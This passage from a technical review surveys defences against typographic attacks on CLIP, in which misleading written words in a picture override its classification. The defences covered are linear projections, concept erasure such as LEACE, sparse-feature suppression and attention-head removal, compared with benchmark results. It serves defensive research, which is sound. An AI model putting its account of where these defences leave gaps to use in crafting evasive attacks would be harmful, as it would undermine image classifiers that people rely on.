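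On car models, the projection also does little to block the added words. Wrong names reduce CLIP's accuracy by 64% of its clean value and the projection's by 61%, compared with 43% and 9% on textures. This may be because names of car models often consist of several words and a year, while the projection was trained on single lower-case words and strings of at most ten letters, or because longer names cover more of the picture. Azuma and Matsui's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

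On ImageNet, they measured a 7.6-point loss in clean accuracy, close to the 6.35 points in the 2022 paper, using a different phrase around the class names. Other papers that print the same row add little evidence. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, list the projection as a baseline and state that they took its scores from Azuma and Matsui. Wang and colleagues' average for the projection on ten clean datasets is also identical to the second decimal, so they either reused the figures or ran the same public matrix on the same images.

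### Comparing scores across models

Results on the three photograph sets can be compared only within a single paper, and sometimes not even then. Unmodified CLIP scores 47.2% on RTA-100 in Azuma and Matsui's comparison but 66% in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which tests a defence based on sparse features. On Disentangling, Defense-Prefix scores 71.9% in its original paper and 83% in the 2025 one. Liu and colleagues report 84.4% for Defense-Prefix with the OpenCLIP model ViT-B/16 and 50.0% with the much larger ViT-bigG/14. In their table, the Defense-Prefix scores are consistent with a set of 180 pictures, while the scores for the unprotected models are consistent with a set of 160, so even neighbouring rows are not exactly comparable.

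PAINT's results vary as much. Ilharco and colleagues measured a 41-point gain on their photographs, but Azuma and Matsui measured only 8 points when they applied the method to ViT-B/32 with different training pictures and a fixed mixing weight of 0.35. Some of the difference comes from the model, since Ilharco and colleagues found that larger CLIP models are more vulnerable to written words but also easier to repair.

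Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its loss of accuracy under attack, but they found that vision transformers with smaller patches tend to be more vulnerable and that ViT-B models trained on LAION data are highly vulnerable. The patch-size finding may resolve the disagreement about model size, because OpenAI's larger vision transformers also have smaller patches. It also limits what we can infer from the projection's results, which all come from ViT-B/32. This model has patches 32 pixels wide and probably reads small writing less well than the ViT-L/14 models do, so the projection has less to remove.

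No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the visual projection on a newer model. Liu and colleagues test five OpenCLIP models on all three photograph sets, but they compare their method, which suppresses attention heads, only with Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. The sparse-feature paper uses the 2022 photographs but does not test the 2022 defence.

Another model would need its own matrix, fitted to that model's embeddings of the training pictures. ViT-L/14's embeddings have 768 numbers instead of 512, and even when two models' embeddings have the same length, the same coordinates have different meanings if the models were trained separately. The fitting itself would take little compute, because the matrix is small and its training needs only stored embeddings. Adding photographs of food and cars to the training pictures would also test whether the losses on those datasets come from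 training on ImageNet or from the limit of 256 dimensions.

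## Other linear and sparse ways to isolate written words

Concept-erasure methods change vectors labelled with some property, and are designed to guarantee that a linear classifier can no longer learn to predict the label from them. The losses that Materzyńska and colleagues used don't guarantee that a new classifier would fail to find the letters. Researchers developed concept erasure mainly to remove gender and race from language models' vectors, but it requires only vectors and labels, so one could also apply it to CLIP's embeddings of pictures with writing.

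The label could record either whether a picture contains writing or which word it contains, and the two call for very different amounts of erasure. Suppose someone draws every string $t$ on every photograph $i$. The resulting shift in the embedding can be split into

$$x_{it} - x_i = m + e_t + r_{it}.$$

Here $m$ is the average shift over all photographs and strings, which is the effect of having any writing at all. The term $e_t$ is what string $t$ adds to $m$ on average, and it averages to zero over the strings. The remainder $r_{it}$ depends on the photograph and averages to zero over the photographs. Erasing the presence of writing means removing the effect of $m$, and erasing the identity of the word means removing every $e_t$.

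### Erasing the presence of writing

The simplest method removes one direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call it mean projection. It computes the average vector of each group, takes the difference between the two averages, and projects all vectors onto the subspace perpendicular to it. For photographs with and without added strings, the difference is $m$, so an embedding $x$ becomes

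$$x - \frac{m\cdot x}{m\cdot m}\,m,$$

and both groups then have the same average. The method needs no training, only labelled examples to average.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had earlier used classifiers to find the directions in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the label and removes the direction the classifier relies on. It repeats this on what is left until new classifiers do no better than always predicting the most common label. With a yes-or-no label, each round removes one dimension.

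Both papers tested their methods on gender in word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished masculine from feminine words with 100% accuracy, and after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP needs 10 to 15 projections to reach this point and mean projection needs one. They attribute the difference to the type of classifier. INLP used a support vector machine here, and its direction depends on the examples closest to the boundary between the groups. Removing that direction can leave most of the two groups far apart, so another classifier can still separate them. Mean projection uses averages, which take every example into account, although a few extreme examples can distort them.

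*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the smallest change that does the job:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The formula subtracts the average and rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. $Q$ then keeps only the directions that correlate with the label in this rescaled space. The last steps undo the rescaling and subtract the result from $x$. (If the embeddings don't vary at all in some directions, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

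For a yes-or-no label such as the presence of writing, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m}\,m.$$

Like mean projection, LEACE moves an embedding only along $m$, but the two methods determine how far to move it differently. Mean projection uses the embedding's whole component along $m$, including any part that comes from the photograph. LEACE gives more weight to directions in which embeddings otherwise vary little, because a shift caused by writing is easier to detect there.

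In an invented two-dimensional example, photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second, and writing shifts every embedding by $m = (0.6, 0.8)$. Two photographs without writing differ by (1, 0). Mean projection turns this difference into (0.64, −0.48), which is 20% shorter and points in a different direction. LEACE turns it into (0.98, −0.03), which is almost unchanged. Both methods map $m$ to zero.

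This matters more when there are several labels. *LEACE* reports an experiment with 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, in which LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Even after INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. In another experiment, LEACE removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

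### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee follows from a theorem in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one, under any convex loss, exactly when all the groups have the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear predictor gives an embedding $x$ the score $a\cdot x + b$, so if two groups have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, a group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average score. Giving every picture this shared average score therefore does at least as well.

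This is a statement about losses, and it doesn't rule out every accurate linear rule. Suppose that, after erasure, ten pictures without writing all have the value 0 along some direction, while nine pictures with writing have −1 and a tenth has 9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't use this direction to separate them. But a rule that labels everything below −0.5 as "writing" classifies 19 of the 20 pictures correctly. Real embeddings are rarely this lopsided, but equal averages guarantee less than the phrase "no linear classifier" suggests.

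Nonlinear classifiers can often recover much more than linear ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors after INLP, when the linear classifier could only guess, and it identified gender with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 81.6% after mean projection. The guarantee also holds only for the examples used to compute the averages. New pictures with other fonts or backgrounds may have slightly different averages.

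Writing can remain detectable within a single kind of picture even after its average shift is erased. Suppose writing shifts photographs of dogs by $m + c$ and photographs of cars by $m - c$, with equally many of each. The average shift is $m$, and erasing it leaves $c$ on the dogs and $-c$ on the cars. A linear classifier trained on all the pictures then has no difference in averages to use, but one trained only on dogs does. This leftover is part of $r_{it}$, which neither kind of label addresses. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem with professions, where gender may be unpredictable across a whole dataset but predictable among the nurses.

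In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in image embeddings. They used LEACE to erase one attribute from the embeddings of celebrity photographs, then tried to predict it separately among photographs with and without a second attribute. Across 85 pairs of attributes, some information about the erased attribute remained within these groups in all four image encoders they tested. They also proved that when the two attributes are correlated, removing the first both overall and within each group destroys all linear information about the second.

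Their proof is a reason not to fit an eraser to ordinary photographs. Writing appears on bottles and book jackets far more often than on dogs, so removing the average difference between pictures with and without writing would also remove part of what distinguishes bottles from dogs. Materzyńska and colleagues avoided this correlation by drawing strings on every photograph, but that doesn't make the shift the same on every object. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each group, but with ImageNet's thousand classes this could require removing more directions than CLIP's embedding has.

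### Why erasing the word takes many dimensions

Erasing only the presence of writing removes $m$ from the decomposition above but leaves $e_t$, so it wouldn't stop a typographic attack. CLIP's score for a class name is linear in the image embedding, up to a scaling that is the same for every class. After erasure, the average score for "iPod" is therefore the same for pictures with and without writing. But that average covers pictures with many different words, so a note with "iPod" written on it can still raise the score for "iPod" as long as other notes lower it.

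However, mean projection could complement the visual projection. The visual projection may still contain a direction that indicates writing of any kind, which is the kind of direction mean projection targets.

To erase the identity of the word, a linear map has to send every $e_t$ to zero. With $n$ words, these vectors sum to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. This is why LEACE removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech. For a fixed list of 100 class names, it would remove at most 99 of ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions, leaving at least 413. INLP could remove many more, since each round with 100 labels can remove up to 100 directions, and five rounds could leave as few as 12.

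With more than 512 words, the $e_t$ can span the whole space, and erasing all of them exactly would give every picture the same embedding. Materzyńska and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of strings, so guaranteeing the erasure of every string may also require erasing the visual content of the photographs.

The vectors $e_t$ are unlikely to fill the space evenly, because all words consist of the same letters. If each letter in each position contributed its own fixed vector, strings of three to ten letters would need at most about 260 directions. Reading worked best with 64 dimensions in the 2022 experiments, which suggests that fewer than 260 directions carry most of the useful differences. Removing only the directions in which the $e_t$ vary most would preserve more information about the photograph, but would lose the guarantee.

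Another option is to label letters instead of words. LEACE makes the covariance between the embedding and a label zero, and it can do this for 26 labels at once, each recording whether a given letter appears. Erasing all 26 would remove at most 26 dimensions and would extend, at least on average, to new words made of the same letters. But it wouldn't remove letter order, so "stop" and "post" could remain distinguishable.

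Erasing even a short list of words could also weaken the embeddings of photographs of the things they name, if spelling and appearance overlap. Only an experiment can settle how much this matters, and none of these four papers includes one on pictures of written words. Ravfogel and colleagues, Haghighatkhah and colleagues, and *LEACE* used text, while He and colleagues used faces and chest X-rays. The experiment would take little compute, since it needs only stored embeddings of the pictures from 2022, and it would show how much of the visual projection's loss on clean photographs is avoidable.

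### Subspaces computed from typed words

*Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) also finds its subspaces with a formula, but from typed words alone. The idea is that nouns tend to name objects and adjectives tend to describe how things look, so directions in which nouns vary but other words don't should carry the content of a picture. The method runs words from WordNet, a large database of English words, through CLIP's text encoder. It excludes words that belong to more than one part of speech, which leaves 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs.

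Let the columns of $X_i$ be the embeddings of the words in class $i$, and let $B$ be a matrix with $k$ orthonormal columns. The method chooses the $B$ that maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\lVert B^\top X_i\rVert_F^2 \;-\; \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert B^\top X_j\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term measures how much of the target class the subspace keeps, and the second how much it keeps of the other classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the paper uses one half. Since the squared norm of a matrix is the trace of the matrix times its transpose, the whole expression equals $\operatorname{tr}(B^\top C_i B)$ with

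$$C_i = (1-\lambda)X_iX_i^\top - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}X_jX_j^\top .$$

The best $B$ consists of the $k$ eigenvectors of $C_i$ with the largest eigenvalues. When the classes differ in size, dividing each term by the number of words keeps the nouns from dominating. Computing all four subspaces took 1.1 seconds once the embeddings were ready.

CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere once they are scaled to length 1, and an ordinary projection moves them off it. A refined version of the paper's method therefore maps the embeddings onto a flat space that touches the sphere at their mean, finds the subspace there, and maps the projected points back to the sphere. This version did better than ordinary projection on almost every dataset.

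Projecting photographs onto the noun subspace improved ViT-B/32's zero-shot accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, including ImageNet (from 56.5% to 57.8%) and Food101 (from 75.2% to 76.3%). The 2022 visual projection lowered accuracy on both, by a wide margin on Food101. But the noun subspace keeps 500 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, and these small gains are weak evidence of how well it would separate a signal as strong as a written word.

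The paper mentions typographic attacks as a sign of entanglement but states that it doesn't focus on written words, and it doesn't test any pictures of them. Its closest test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The noun subspace projection raised MNIST accuracy from 29.1% to 29.8% with ViT-B/32 and from 48.0% to 55.0% with ViT-B/16, but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.9% with ViT-L/14. The projection evidently doesn't stop CLIP from reading digits.

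There is also reason to doubt that typed words alone could separate spelling from appearance. The embedding of a typed word has to match both pictures of the thing and pictures of the word, so it mixes the two. Comparing nouns with adjectives doesn't isolate spelling, because every part of speech has it. Subspaces for narrower topics work better with this kind of data. The paper built one from 2,758 animal names, and an image generator given "a photo of a crane" then drew the bird instead of the machine.

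The same formula might still work with different data. The target class could be copies of one photograph with different strings written on them, after subtracting their average, and the other class could be plain photographs. The leading eigenvectors would then be directions in which strings differ a lot and photographs differ little. Swapping the classes would give a visual subspace. Comparing these results with the trained matrices would show whether the contrastive losses are worth using.

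### Suppressing sparse features that respond to writing

All these methods remove the same directions from every picture. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* instead removes directions only when they are active. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector $z$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = b + \sum_j f_j(z)\,n_j + \varepsilon(z).$$

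Each feature has a fixed direction $n_j$ and an activation $f_j(z)$, which is zero for most features in most pictures. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the part the dictionary does not reproduce. For ViT-B/32, whose internal vectors have 768 numbers, the dictionary had 49,152 features. The general-purpose autoencoders learned from ImageNet pictures without any labels.

To find features for writing, the researchers took ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and made a copy in which every picture had a misleading word on it. They selected each feature whose average activation was higher on the copy by more than a threshold $\tau$:

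$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{with word}} f_j \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{without}} f_j \;>\; \tau .$$

They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected feature's direction. With $\tau = 1$, this gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. They chose both thresholds on separate validation pictures. At test time, they set these features' activations to zero at the last residual layer, just before CLIP computes the final embedding.

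The first step again uses a mean difference, this time for each feature separately, which favours features that respond to many words. If the added words were the hundred class names in equal shares, a feature that responded only to "frisbee" would need an average activation above 100 on that word to pass the threshold. A feature for writing in general, or for a common group of letters such as "-ing", would pass far more easily. The second step can add more specific features. Although a cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that close. The paper doesn't report how many of the 495 features each step contributed.

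The table gives accuracy on the three sets of photographed attacks. The learned prefix is Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Learned prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressed features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The paper claims the best result so far on the PAINT photographs, but its method beats the prefix there by only about one picture out of 110. On the other two sets, the prefix alone does slightly better. The two methods are easy to combine because the prefix changes only the text side of CLIP and the suppression changes only the image side. Adding the suppression raises the prefix's score on Disentangling by five points, or about nine pictures, but doesn't raise it on RTA-100. So the two methods seem to prevent mostly the same errors.

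### Removing features or removing a subspace

Feature suppression and the visual projection intervene at nearly the same place in the same model. Their tests started from different baselines, but the results can be compared by the share of unprotected CLIP's errors each method removed. On Disentangling, the visual projection removed 61% in Azuma and Matsui's test, and feature suppression removed 54%. On RTA-100, the shares were 20% and 18%, and on the PAINT photographs both were 11%. The protection looks similar, although some of CLIP's errors have nothing to do with writing, and the number of those errors may differ between the tests.

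The cost is very different. Feature suppression lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points, while the visual projection lowered it by 7.6 points in Azuma and Matsui's test. If the dictionary's error term stays in place, suppressing a set $F$ of features changes the vector to

$$z' = z - \sum_{j\in F} f_j(z)\,n_j .$$

In a picture without writing, most of these activations should be near zero, so suppressing them hardly changes the vector. A fixed projection removes the same directions from every vector, so if a direction carries letters in one picture and the texture of a dish in another, the projection removes both. The 495 feature directions could span up to 495 of the 768 dimensions, and projecting all of them out would probably ruin the model. Suppression can use this many features because only a few are active at a time.

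This flexibility comes without a guarantee that all the writing is removed. A feature may fail to respond to an unusual font or a rare word, leaving that word in the vector. Information about the writing can also remain in the error term. One of the paper's dictionaries for the last layer left 22% of the variance unexplained, although the paper doesn't specify which dictionary it used against the attacks. The paper also didn't test whether a new classifier trained on the changed vectors could still read the words.

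The small drop in accuracy on ImageNet also needs checking on other datasets. The general-purpose dictionaries were learned from ImageNet pictures, and the visual projection, also learned from ImageNet, lowered accuracy most on food and cars. The paper reports no clean accuracy on such datasets for the 495 features. It also reports no control with randomly chosen features for attacks, though its other experiments included such controls, and suppressing random features usually changed little.

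Those other experiments suggest that the last layer may not be the best place to intervene. When the researchers suppressed features for blond hair to classify gender more accurately in celebrity photographs, the middle layers worked best. For the backgrounds behind birds, the best layer was the third or the sixth, depending on how much accuracy they allowed the other groups to lose. They tested writing only at the last layer, where the network could already have mixed it with the rest of the picture.

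## The attention heads that carry written words into the embedding

Information about a written word can reach the class token only through attention heads. If a few heads carry most of this information, disabling only those heads would block most of it before the network mixes it with information about the object.

### The embedding as a sum over heads

Because every layer adds its output to the class token and the final map is linear, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write the image embedding as a sum of separate contributions:

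$$x = Us + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l} Uq_l, \qquad c_{l,h} = U\,H_{l,h}\sum_i a_i z_i .$$

Here $U$ is the final linear map, $s$ is the class token's starting value, and $q_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to the class token. Head $h$ in layer $l$ averages the vectors $z_i$ of all tokens, using its attention weights $a_i$, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix $H_{l,h}$. (The network also rescales vectors at several points, which the formula leaves out for simplicity.)

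Each head can write only into a small subspace. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits attention in the same way and gives a head's dimension as the width of the token vectors divided by the number of heads. For ViT-B/16 this is 768/12 = 64, so a head's output lies in the same subspace of at most 64 dimensions for every image. The spelling subspace from 2022 also has 64 dimensions, but this is a coincidence, since the network's design determines the size of a head.

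To find out which terms of the sum matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced different groups of terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured the fall in zero-shot accuracy. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points across three OpenCLIP models. Replacing the terms of all attention layers except the last four made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when they replaced those four as well.

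The TextSpan algorithm searches for text that describes what each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 contributes. It starts with 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the sentence whose embedding direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across pictures, removes that direction from the outputs and from the other sentences' embeddings, and repeats. For head 8 in layer 22, the first five sentences it picks describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads seem to specialize in colours, shapes, places or the number of objects. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) also identifies head 8 in layer 22 of the large OpenCLIP model as a letter head.

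A list of single letters doesn't show whether this head also carries whole words, and Gandelsman and colleagues didn't test it against typographic attacks. But they did find that removing heads with a known role can reduce a similar kind of error. When they removed the heads that describe places, ViT-L's accuracy on the hardest group in a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten randomly chosen heads instead gave at most 57.7% in five trials.

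The sum also misses indirect effects, because it records only what a head adds directly to the embedding. A head in the middle of the network can write a word into the class token for later layers to process and pass on, so it may matter a lot even if its own term in the sum is unimportant.

### Where the word enters the class token

Hufe and colleagues trained their word and object probes on the class token after every layer. In every model from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, word accuracy stays low in the early layers and then rises sharply in the second half, whereas object accuracy rises gradually.

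These probes use only the class token. The patch tokens that cover the letters may contain the word much earlier, so the sharp rise marks where heads move the word into the class token, not necessarily where the network first recognizes it.

Within a layer, attention tends to make both the word and the object easier for a linear probe to identify, while the MLP tends to make them harder to identify. In the middle layers of ViT-B, the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance also rises after attention and falls after the MLP. These results are consistent with heads supplying the information and MLPs compressing it, though two of the last three MLPs in ViT-B increase the number of components.

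### Finding the heads and testing what they do

To find the responsible heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. The text always covered the lowest two rows of patches. For each head, they added up the share of its attention to patches that fell on the text:

$$T_{l,h} = \sum_{\text{pictures}} \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}.$$

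The sums over $t$ exclude the class token's attention to itself. In ViT-B/16, which divides a picture into 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would put a seventh of it on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, score more than two standard deviations above the average. Word accuracy rises only after the layers that contain these heads.

A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also get a high score, so the method then tests the heads by removing them one at a time, starting with the highest score. It removes a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and keeps the removal only if accuracy improves on ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names on them. The search stops when accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help. In ViT-B, it removes 8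 of 144 heads.

This search is greedy, so it can miss heads that help only in combination. It also uses labelled pictures, so the final accuracy on those same pictures is a weak test of whether the heads carry words.

A separate experiment varies how much the selected heads take from the picture. Attention weights must sum to 1, and when a picture has no writing, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B leaves more of its weight on the class token itself. Hufe and colleagues set this weight to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches:

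$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_{u} a_u}.$$

If a head has weights of 0.6 on the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 on two patches, setting $\alpha = 0.4$ raises the patch weights to 0.15 and 0.45. Across pictures with wrong names, a higher $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective and a lower $\alpha$ made them more effective. One caption in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. The selected heads therefore carry the attack, and their influence can be increased or decreased. The experiment doesn't compare them with other heads, so it doesn't show that only these heads carry the attack.

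### What removing them gains and costs

The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal. Disentangling is the 2022 set of objects with paper notes. On IIIT5K, the task is to pick the word shown in a cropped photograph from 50 candidates.

| Model | Heads removed | Disentangling | Clean ImageNet-100 | IIIT5K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
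| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

ViT-B gains 31.1 points on Disentangling, and its accuracy on clean pictures rises by 0.6 points. Gains on Disentangling vary a lot between models, but the set shows only about twenty objects. On ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names written on them, all five models gain between 17 and 22 points.

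The altered models are worse at reading. ViT-B loses 30.5 points on IIIT5K, more than half of its score. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only where protection from misleading text matters more than reading. With 50 candidates, guessing would be right 2% of the time, and ViT-B still identifies the word about twelve times as often. Some information about letters evidently reaches the class token through other heads, and a newly trained probe might recover more of it than this comparison with typed words does.

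A much simpler defence works better on the synthetic attacks. Hufe and colleagues used software to detect text in each picture and blurred it. On ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names added, blurring gave higher accuracy than head removal in all five models, by 1.7 points for ViT-B (68.5% against 66.8%) and by 10.8 points for ViT-G. It changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. Combining blurring with head removal brought almost no further gain.

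Detecting text takes extra computation for every picture, while removing heads is a one-time change. The comparison also uses software-added words in three standard fonts, which are easy for a text detector to find, and doesn't include photographed notes. Still, anyone who only needs protection from clearly visible text has little reason to prefer head removal on accuracy alone. The stronger argument for head removal is that it shows which parts of the network carry written words into the embedding.

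Removing heads also works on WhyLesionCLIP, a model built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Misleading labels lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%. For this test, the researchers reselected the heads using labelled lesion photographs.

### A dictionary for each head

High attention on letters doesn't show what a head passes on. It could attend to a note and convey the colour of the paper. Liu and colleagues therefore analysed the outputs of the heads with sparse dictionaries, one for each head. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, with encoder $E_h$, the features of a layer with $n$ heads are

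$$f = \sigma\big([E_1o_1, \dots, E_n o_n] + b\big), \qquad \hat{y} = Df + d .$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training on ImageNet pictures, without labels, makes $\hat{y}$ match the combined output that the attention layer adds to the token. Each encoder receives the output of a single head, so each feature belongs to one head. The researchers did this for the last fifth of the layers.

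They then used two scores to find heads whose features respond to writing. The Clarity Score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. For $N$ such pictures, with CLIP embeddings $u_i$ scaled to length 1, it is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j .$$

A feature that responds to Siamese cats gets a high score because the pictures it responds to look alike, while one that responds to the words "Tamron" and "Tabor" in otherwise unrelated pictures gets a low score. This method needs no labels or added text.

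The text attribution score asks whether a feature gets its activation from the letters. For each picture, the researchers shrank the image by a fifth along one side and wrote a word in the freed strip, so that they knew which patches contained text. Let $g_i$ be how strongly token $i$ would activate the feature, and $a_i$ the attention weight on that token. The activation is $\beta = \sum_i a_ig_i$, and its gradient with respect to the attention score of token $i$, before the weights are normalized to sum to 1, is

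$$r_i = a_i\,(g_i - \beta).$$

A positive $r_i$ means that more attention to that token would strengthen the feature. Let $R_{\text{text}}$ be the average of the positive parts of $r_i$ over the patches with text, and $R_{\text{rest}}$ the same average over the other patches. The normalized score is

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{rest}}}.$$

In an invented example, a head has weights of 0.5 on the class token, 0.3 on a text patch and 0.2 on an object patch, and the values of $g_i$ are 0, 4 and 2. Then $\beta = 1.6$, the gradients are −0.80, 0.72 and 0.08, and the score is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, which means the feature depends mainly on the text.

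Each head's score is an average over its features. Liu and colleagues selected the heads with unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution for their layer. They set $\alpha = 1$ in these heads, so each one passes on only what was already in the class token and nothing from the patches.

The table shows average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models. The last column shows accuracy on a new set of ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model had added neon signs, billboards and other writing.

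| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Inserted writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score with gating | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution with gating | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

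Selecting heads by clarity raises accuracy on Disentangling from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 point. The Dyslexify row comes from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. Hufe and colleagues used more data and reported average accuracies of 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on the PAINT photographs. The new method is clearly better than these published results only on Disentangling.

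The two groups evidently used different versions of that set, with 160 and 180 pictures. Adding 20 correct answers to the 160-picture results gives 52.2%, 52.2%, 46.1%, 58.9% and 48.9% for the five models, while Hufe and colleagues measured 53.9%, 50.6%, 45.6%, 57.8% and 48.3%. The close match supports the guess that the 20 extra pictures show objects without a misleading word. If so, the published Dyslexify average corresponds to about 67% on the pictures that do have one, and the new method's lead is larger than it appears.

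The two methods also act at different depths. Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12 (counting from zero), whereas Liu and colleagues changed only heads in the last fifth of the network. Both methods raise ViT-B's accuracy on Disentangling to about 85%, so an intervention can apparently block a written word either where it first enters the class token or where late heads bring it into the final embedding.

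### Random heads and other controls

Silencing heads at random could also help, since any set might include some that carry words. Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets for each model, each as large as the set selected by clarity and from the same late layers. Silencing the random sets changed accuracy under attack by an average of between -5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model. Silencing the selected set raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. If the selected set were no better than random, it would have a 1-in-21 chance of beating all 20 in any one model. Silencing the random sets also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, so the late layers contain many heads that are important for classifying them.

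Other controls are less favourable to the dictionaries. The researchers silenced each head alone, measured how much accuracy recovered, and compared these effects with the rankings from different scores. In ViT-B/16, the text attribution score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the true effect. A simpler gradient measure that uses no dictionary reached 0.65 and also did better in ViT-H/14, so sparse features aren't needed to find the heads if one can add text to pictures.

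The Clarity Score depends on separate dictionaries. When a single dictionary covered all heads, its correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

The Clarity Score can be misled by the same confusion it is meant to locate. CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, so a feature that responds to one word can look as coherent as a feature for cats. When the researchers added words from a list of only five to the pictures used for scoring, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. The correlation held up when they used DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, to compare the same pictures. The score therefore works best on varied pictures in which few words recur.

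### Silencing heads only when they respond

Silencing a head on every picture also removes whatever else it contributes. The largest loss on clean pictures was 3.3 points, for ViT-bigG with heads selected by clarity. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate that measures the length $\varphi$ of the vector a head adds to the class token. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s_\varphi$ of this length on pictures without text, and silenced the head only when

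$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{s_\varphi} > \theta .$$

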